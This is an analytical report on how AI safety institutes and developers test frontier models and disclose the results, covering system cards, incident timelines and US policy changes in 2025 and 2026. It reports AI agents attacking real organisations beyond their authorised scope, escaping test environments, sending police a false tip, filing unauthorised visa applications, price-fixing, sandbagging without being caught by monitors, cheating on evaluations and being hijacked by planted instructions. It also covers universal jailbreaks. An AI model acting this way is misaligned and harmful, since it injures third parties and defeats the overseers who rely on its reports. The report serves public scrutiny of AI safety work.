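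The missing comparison was important because the system card's overview describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, while in UK AISI's test Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as Sol. These claims can both be true because the tests covered different work. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work and found that flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34. UK AISI chose hard hacking problems with a tempting way to cheat. Readers needed both sets of numbers, since OpenAI's are the better guide to everyday coding and UK AISI's are the better guide to an agent stuck on a security task.

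American practice has varied in how much it discloses. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint overview of their tests of OpenAI's o1, with findings for each subject and a longer technical report (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it named none of the models and gave none of the results. Secrecy makes sense for an unreleased product or a weapons test, but it prevents outsiders from using the figure of 40 to judge how good the testing is.

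An institute may also publish its results too late to inform a model's first users. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's public release, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate verification to use its cyber functions.

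### Did the institutes find anything the companies had missed?

In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first its experts thought that other protections prevented anyone from exploiting either flaw. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hostile content takes over an AI agent's behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

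OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The product was already on sale, which is strong evidence that outside testers can add to a company's own testing. The testers found the flaws after release, when testing gets less attention than it does before deployment.

UK AISI's tests of the biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, and others described configuration faults that let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. OpenAI reports that, in the institute's view, finding a universal jailbreak by the end took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that the company would probably have banned real attackers before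 they succeeded. OpenAI's own testing and other outside campaigns totalled more than 5,000 hours, but OpenAI doesn't say which of these flaws they would have caught.

The account of CAISI's work with Anthropic is less detailed. NIST says that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues, and that both described concrete improvements that resulted. It is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic's own staff already knew about the issues.

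The wider record suggests that safeguards have improved but are still not secure. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises UK AISI's report of December 2025. The institute found a way past the protections of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The companies must be responsible for some of this improvement, and nobody has measured how much the institutes contributed.

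The contribution of the capability tests is harder to judge. UK AISI's post on Mythos Preview doesn't compare its results with Anthropic's, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic learned anything from the tests. OpenAI had its own test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its task, so it was at least looking for the same fault that UK AISI found. The system card doesn't present UK AISI's finding as either a surprise or a confirmation.

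An institute can also do something that a single company can't easily do, which is to put unreleased models from rival companies through the same tests. When GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's ranges, the institute took this as a sign that cyber skills were not improving in just one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (The two institutes have also jointly tested a Chinese model, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records.)

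Repeated tests also reveal trends. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, though the institute could not yet say whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Tracking these trends would help a government plan its cyber defences even if every company already knew its own scores.

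### What if the model knows it is being tested?

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo found that in 41.1% of samples, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in the tests, but Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of evaluation and so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

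UK AISI had the opposite worry. Its test found a lot of misbehaviour, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that its victims were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. The institute replied that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that attacks whenever it thinks the target is fake will eventually mistake a real target for a fake one. At the time of the system card, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments.

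Hiding a test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 the institute reported putting an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together some of the institute's recent research.

Reading the reasoning trace helps, but perhaps not for much longer. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning. Among traces of a similar moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When Astra was told to think about anything except a history question, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and still gave the right answer. OpenAI also found that, when instructed to, Astra could sandbag (deliberately do badly on an evaluation)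 without its monitors noticing. This evidence comes largely from cases in which OpenAI had told the model to evade detection, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. Still, a poor score on a dangerous-capability test, once fairly good evidence that a model lacked the capability, is becoming less reliable.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score may therefore partly reflect a shortcut in the test, so testers need time to read transcripts as well as count successes.

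### What can an institute do with a bad result?

A government institute can warn about a model but cannot delay its launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with UK AISI's supply-chain findings in the system card, and argued that the model's better overall alignment, together with its safeguards and monitoring, made the release acceptable. UK AISI agreed that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it had found, but added that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

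The company also controls most of what happens before the result, including which version of the model the testers get, when they get it, and whether they can read the model's reasoning. Small choices like these affect the conclusions. For example, Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. A company can also leave an institute out altogether, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026.

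An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of them. UK AISI says its safeguard work is meant to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. It needs developers' trust to help them, but informing governments may mean publishing things the companies would prefer to keep quiet. The institute did publish an unflattering comparison in the case of Astra, which counts against the suspicion that it softens its findings, although outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

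OpenAI argues that continuing cooperation can achieve more than a single test before launch. The repairs of 2025 support this argument, because they came from months of repeated attacks on a willing company's product. A legal right to inspect would not automatically produce weekly meetings between engineers. But the argument applies only to companies that want to cooperate, and an institute has no way to deal with one that doesn't.

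Testing can also do harm. In 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute said it had deliberately allowed internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have, and had not revisited that choice quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made the test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker could look things up and download new tools.

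## Do companies disclose their own safety evaluations?

Nearly everything the public knows about how a company tested its model comes from that company, usually in a system card. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leading developers promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly. Within fourteen months, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each released a major model without a system card.

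### Three releases in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.

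OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. A month later it published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page. xAI also launched Grok 4 without a card, on 9 July. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but xAI did not publish a model card until 20 August, six weeks after launch.

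OpenAI had the best excuse, because two days after GPT-4.1 it released a stronger model, o3, with a full system card. Google's explanation is weaker, because "experimental" describes a company's plans for a model, not how many people are using it or what they could do with it. Each company kept to its own reading of the promise by choosing how to label its model.

Practice at OpenAI and Anthropic has since improved. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on launch day in September 2026 and included unfavorable findings by UK AISI and Apollo. Anthropic's cards also include unfavorable material. According to a later account by Anthropic, one card describes how Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical in a business simulation, then reasoned its way into doing it.

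Other companies' disclosures are less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with expanding its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but finds it unclear which body inside the company can stop a release. It also finds that xAI had no data on its models' ability to do AI research and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a safety framework.

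### What do the independent scores measure?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual Stanford-led study, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

Some of that fall comes from changes in the measurement. The 2025 edition changed its indicators for the first time and added four companies, for a total of 13. The added companies can't explain the whole fall, because if the other nine had still averaged 58, the four would have had to score about zero to bring the average down to 40. The new indicators could explain much more of it, but nobody can separate their effect from a real decline without rescoring the older disclosures.

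The index also covers much more than safety tests, including training data and computing power, where companies were most secretive. So a low score doesn't show that a company hid its evaluations. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on what each company chooses to prioritise rather than on industry-wide incentives. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest. That may mean business customers ask harder questions, though four companies is a small sample.

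The AI Safety Index is more directly relevant, but also more subjective. For its summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, organised into 37 indicators across six domains, including information sharing. The experts graded each domain from A to F using weights they chose themselves, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades on a four-point scale. Evidence collection stopped on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover that summer's incidents.

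eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest on the index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports failing grades for xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47).

Some of these low marks reflect a lack of information from the companies. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had only public material to go on. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify. Because the index combines disclosure with safety, a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly, which is a fair judgment of its disclosure but not of its safety. The index also covers matters such as military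 contracts, and its publisher has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The specific gaps it identifies are more useful than small differences in score.

### Do the published results support the claims?

Companies that publish safety evaluations do not always justify the conclusions they draw from them. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results implied that a model was safe, even though the models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model card reported that a model answered 60% of expert virology questions correctly and concluded that it gave novices no serious help with a weapon, readers would need to know what score would have led to the opposite conclusion,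 and why. A year later, the AI Safety Index still criticized some companies' safety frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds.

Anthropic's incidents of 2026 are an unusual chance to compare pre-release testing with what models did on the real internet. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and four models attacked real organisations. Anthropic says that earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same faults, but that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits.

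All of this happened in the kind of evaluations Anthropic runs before release, so the company probably had the evidence in its files but had not read it when it wrote the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5.

The company's account of what went wrong also changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September follow-up. Researchers had rerun the model from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards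 whatever let it continue, and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

Other details also turned out to be less reassuring than they had seemed. In July Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but in the reruns the model mostly continued. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and the September post added that the model had deleted records.

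Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that makes it look worse. Companies write system cards to meet launch dates, and most are never corrected. The July post was also written under time pressure, since Anthropic says it limited its first analysis to disclose quickly. Readers should treat any company's early explanation of a model's motives as provisional, and the counts and dates as somewhat more reliable.

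### Models that never get a card

A system card may include little about the weeks of internal deployment before a launch, and a model used only inside the company may never have one.

Anthropic's July disclosure described an internal research model that was roughly as capable as Mythos 5 and that the company did not plan to release. While looking for its target, the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. This happened in a test, not in internal deployment, but outsiders can't observe either. They learned that the model existed and what it could do because it broke into the application and Anthropic chose to disclose that.

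A public system card could accurately describe a model's blocking filters even if contractors were using the model without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an admission in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access with an internal setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous requests. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody could review the conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of these vendors.

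The AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, staff use a model widely. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models outside system cards, with criteria for what to report and when.

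### Who learned of the incidents of 2026, and when?

An incident is a better test of disclosure than a launch, because the company doesn't choose the date. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a closed test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and data. The dates given below for the attack come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it.

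| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public, 21 July |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | The testing partner and the organisations, 27 July; the public, 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into other organisations' systems | January | August | The affected parties, then the public in September |
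| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October; the public, 9 October |
| An Anthropic test model submits 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | The State Department, 8 October; the public, 9 October |

TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that OpenAI models had also broken into government websites in Australia and the United States, and that these cases were public before Anthropic's October report. The Australian site was the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

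Anthropic's AI agent more likely filed the 20 visa applications between May and August 2026, though sources disagree. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, gives those dates for all 20, as does HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would mean that Anthropic missed them for over a year.

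The developers mostly told people about incidents within days of discovering them, but took far longer to discover them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police, and it took about seven months to discover the Opus 4.6 intrusion. Deadlines in state law that run from discovery wouldn't limit the delay before it, and they give a company a small reason not to look too hard.

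The victims couldn't be relied on to report incidents either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI did, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach in July had noticed an intrusion. A spam filter caught the murder tip before any investigator saw it.

OpenAI's disclosure did help. Anthropic began its own review two days later and searched 141,006 test runs. The search missed some incidents, and Anthropic found the fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing of similar severity. The October cases came from a still broader search for milder misbehaviour. The fourth incident, an intrusion found because an outsider requested the files, is a better argument for outside access than most theoretical ones.

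The October report omitted some details. It described the false tip and a form submitted to a federal agency against instructions, but did not name any of the outside bodies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says some of them had asked not to be named. The public learned about the visas from the State Department and about the murder tip from the Philadelphia police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese summary of a Washington Post report, notes that Anthropic also did not say how many incidents it had found.

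Representative Greg Casar also received only part of the information he demanded. He made the demand on 10 August and received an answer on 24 August. A follow-up letter published by his office lists what was still missing, including Anthropic's internal rules on when staff must report an incident to the company's leadership, the people affected and the government.

### The case for saying less

Some secrecy protects people other than the company. Anthropic withheld the names of agencies partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their websites. One of its agents had used a design flaw in a state government's site to get public data without paying, and publishing the site's address before the flaw was fixed would invite others to exploit it. This reason no longer applies once the agency fixes the flaw, so a company that relies on it should be able to say when it will publish the withheld details.

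Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes claim, because a test score reveals very little about how a company built its model. Test questions are more sensitive, since they lose their value once future models have trained on them. Detailed descriptions of safeguards are also more sensitive than scores.

Legal exposure also discourages disclosure. If a developer honestly reports what its model did to somebody else's database, a plaintiff can quote the report as an admission, so lawyers will tell the developer to write as little as possible. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack.

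The worry that companies will be punished for disclosing problems is harder to answer. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more problems to disclose than one that searches none, and newspapers will then report how many it disclosed. Clayton cited Anthropic's visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. On the day of the disclosure, his force told every AI company that notification was "not optional", but named no penalty. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that its public statements on AI safety could make it a target for selective investigations or visa actions against its staff. Such filings list even remote risks, so the warning shows little more than that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger worth mentioning.

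The usual reply to these objections is tiered disclosure, in which the government gets the full results and the public gets a summary. This works well for keeping useful details from attackers, and reasonably well for protecting trade secrets if officials can keep them confidential. It does much less to protect companies from legal exposure or punishment, because the government is the body most able to punish them.

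A dispute between Anthropic and the White House in June 2026 shows how difficult disclosure can be. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to its Mythos model, and officials approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Officials said the company took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld the firm's name. Amazon then told the government about a security vulnerability in Anthropic's newest model, and the administration used export controls to force the model off the market three days after its wide release. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June.

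Silence would not have protected Anthropic, though a developer could conclude from this that anything the government hears may lead to the loss of a product. The officials learned of the vulnerability from another company. Their complaint was about late and incomplete disclosure, so a complete list on time might have protected Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that by September the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a threat to its supply chain and the company was suing over it. The stronger lesson is that full disclosure to government is a lot to ask of a company that is in court against part of that government, unless rules limit what officials may do with the information.

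Tiered disclosure has two other weaknesses. Readers of the public summary can't check that it matches the full version, so someone else has to. It also leaves out the people who most urgently need the information. The Philadelphia police needed the date and wording of the false tip, and neither a classified briefing in Washington nor an anonymised public report would have given them these in time. A working scheme would need a separate way to notify the people affected, with its own short deadline, though even this would pass on only what the company had already found.

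### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company over a long period, with access to models and records that never appear in a system card. In principle, this covers internal deployment as well as launches.

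Anthropic already had a limited version of this. Its agreement with METR, announced earlier that month, lets METR read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much broader than METR's three-week test of one monitoring system in March. But the agreement covers an investigation of four known incidents and runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Because Anthropic could still refuse an extension, METR has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

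The value of the pledges will depend on who picks the evaluators, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can dismiss them. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it did not settle these points. The accord is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members of Congress were still discussing whether to require continuous independent evaluation. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

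## What did deregulation change at the American institute in 2025?

For nearly fifteen months, Executive Order 14110 gave the American government a legal way to make AI developers hand over their test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with dozens of President Biden's other orders. The text opens with complaints about inflation, diversity programmes and the border, and gives no separate reason for dropping the order on AI.

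The reasons followed three days later in Executive Order 14179, which treated existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. It directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

The reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed four months earlier depended on the revoked order, so the bureau no longer had an instruction to collect the reports. The immediate loss to the government was small because the reporting duty had produced little more than one survey, but the duty would have started to matter as the next generation of models crossed the reporting threshold. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it to require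 reports again, but would face the same doubts about scope.

The institute survived the revocation of the president's order because the Commerce Department had created it. For the same reason, a commerce secretary could rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress.

### From Paris to a new name

Vice President JD Vance told other governments about the new attitude at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He mainly argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that safety rules requested by large established companies may serve those companies better than the public. His suspicion is reasonable, because the fixed costs of compliance are harder on small firms. But the reporting duty was a poor example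 of the problem, since only a few rich companies would have had to comply.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month, and the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recently hired employees. NIST dismissed far fewer in March, and it is unclear how many of those worked at the institute. But because the institute was little more than a year old, most of its staff were recent hires, and the threat alone gave them a reason to look for other jobs.

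In March WIRED reported that NIST had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the cooperation agreement it sent to outside partners in a research consortium. NIST instead asked the partners to help reduce "ideological bias". OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute their models under separate agreements.

On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In his next sentence he promised that AI systems would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy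 School the next day, called this "somewhat contradictory".

The list of tasks in the same statement is clearer. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or spy on a system. It would also represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

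People disagreed about how much the renaming changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise reported that CAISI would keep developing guidance and running tests, with more attention to AI's commercial potential. A month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness.

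MacKenzie is closer to the truth for a company with an unreleased model, because the tests for hacking and weapons continued, along with the access they need. Carvao is right about the rest of the list, which contains nothing on bias, privacy or civil rights. The task of opposing foreign regulation can also conflict with testing. If CAISI published a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

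The action plan, published in July 2025, called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The plan had no legal force over companies and, as a policy document, provided no funding.

The institute never had much money. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, this would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

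| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Understand and define the risks of AI, and offer guidance on reducing them | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing; keep American AI secure and competitive |
| Legal basis | A Commerce Department decision, with tasks for NIST in Executive Order 14110 | A Commerce Department decision, with tasks in the AI Action Plan |
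| Power to compel reports | None of its own; BIS could demand them under the order | None, and BIS has lost its instruction to collect them |
| Money | About a tenth of British funding, on a loose comparison | $10 million a year in 2026, about an eighth of British funding |
| Staff | Small; first director left in February 2025 | Small; no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Subjects tested | Cyber, biology, software development | Cyber, biology, chemical weapons; security, censorship and adoption of Chinese models |
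| Agreements with companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026 |

The two budget figures are too rough to show whether the budget rose or fell. Compulsory reporting to the federal government ended in 2025, but voluntary testing continued with little interruption. CAISI was working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent within weeks of the institute being renamed.

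### Testing China's models

The institute's largest new task was studying foreign rivals. The action plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the first, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

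The American models did better on nearly everything. The performance gap was widest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The security gap was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

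The finding on cost is the weakest. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its summary cites only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance. A comparison with a different American model could have given a different result.

Lutnick presented all this as a victory, saying the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted the label "adversary AI". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, surveillance or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights, although people online were reading it as if it did.

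Hartford is right about backdoors. Anyone may download the weights, and a company that runs them on its own computers does not have to send its data to China. But the model it runs is one that strangers can easily hijack. In its summary, CAISI reports the hijacking risk and does not claim to have found a backdoor, so Hartford's objection applies more to the panic than to the tests.

A broader criticism is that the evaluations serve trade policy. The secretary who announced the results is responsible for promoting American exports. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that by July 2026 the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese AI firms over claims that they had trained their models on the output of American ones. An agency whose results go to these officials could choose comparisons that suit them.

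The later evaluations are the best reply, because they include favorable as well as unfavorable findings about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (November 2025) found that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had overtaken DeepSeek and that more Chinese companies were becoming leading AI developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the American frontier.

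CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most fully. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then placed GLM-5.2 on a common scale with older models using item response theory, a technique from exam design that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each candidate's ability. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger will solve it about 91% of the time.

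| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

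The four models score almost the same on the public science and mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. Their scores differ more on long practical tasks, especially on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

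CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about equal in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute reached the same result on cyber with its own set of 70 tasks. It also found that the lag had shrunk since 2025, when it was between six and ten months. Britain has its own interests, but its agreement makes it hard to dismiss the American figure as propaganda.

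CAISI even found a security strength in a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, whereas hijacking had been one of DeepSeek's worst results in 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

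CAISI discloses a bias in its safeguard comparison. It tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with no added filters. This is fair to a buyer choosing between products, but the results partly reflect the filters rather than the models. In any case, anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals. If the best open model is four months behind in hacking, safeguards on closed American models may give defenders only about four months before attackers have a similar model without safeguards.

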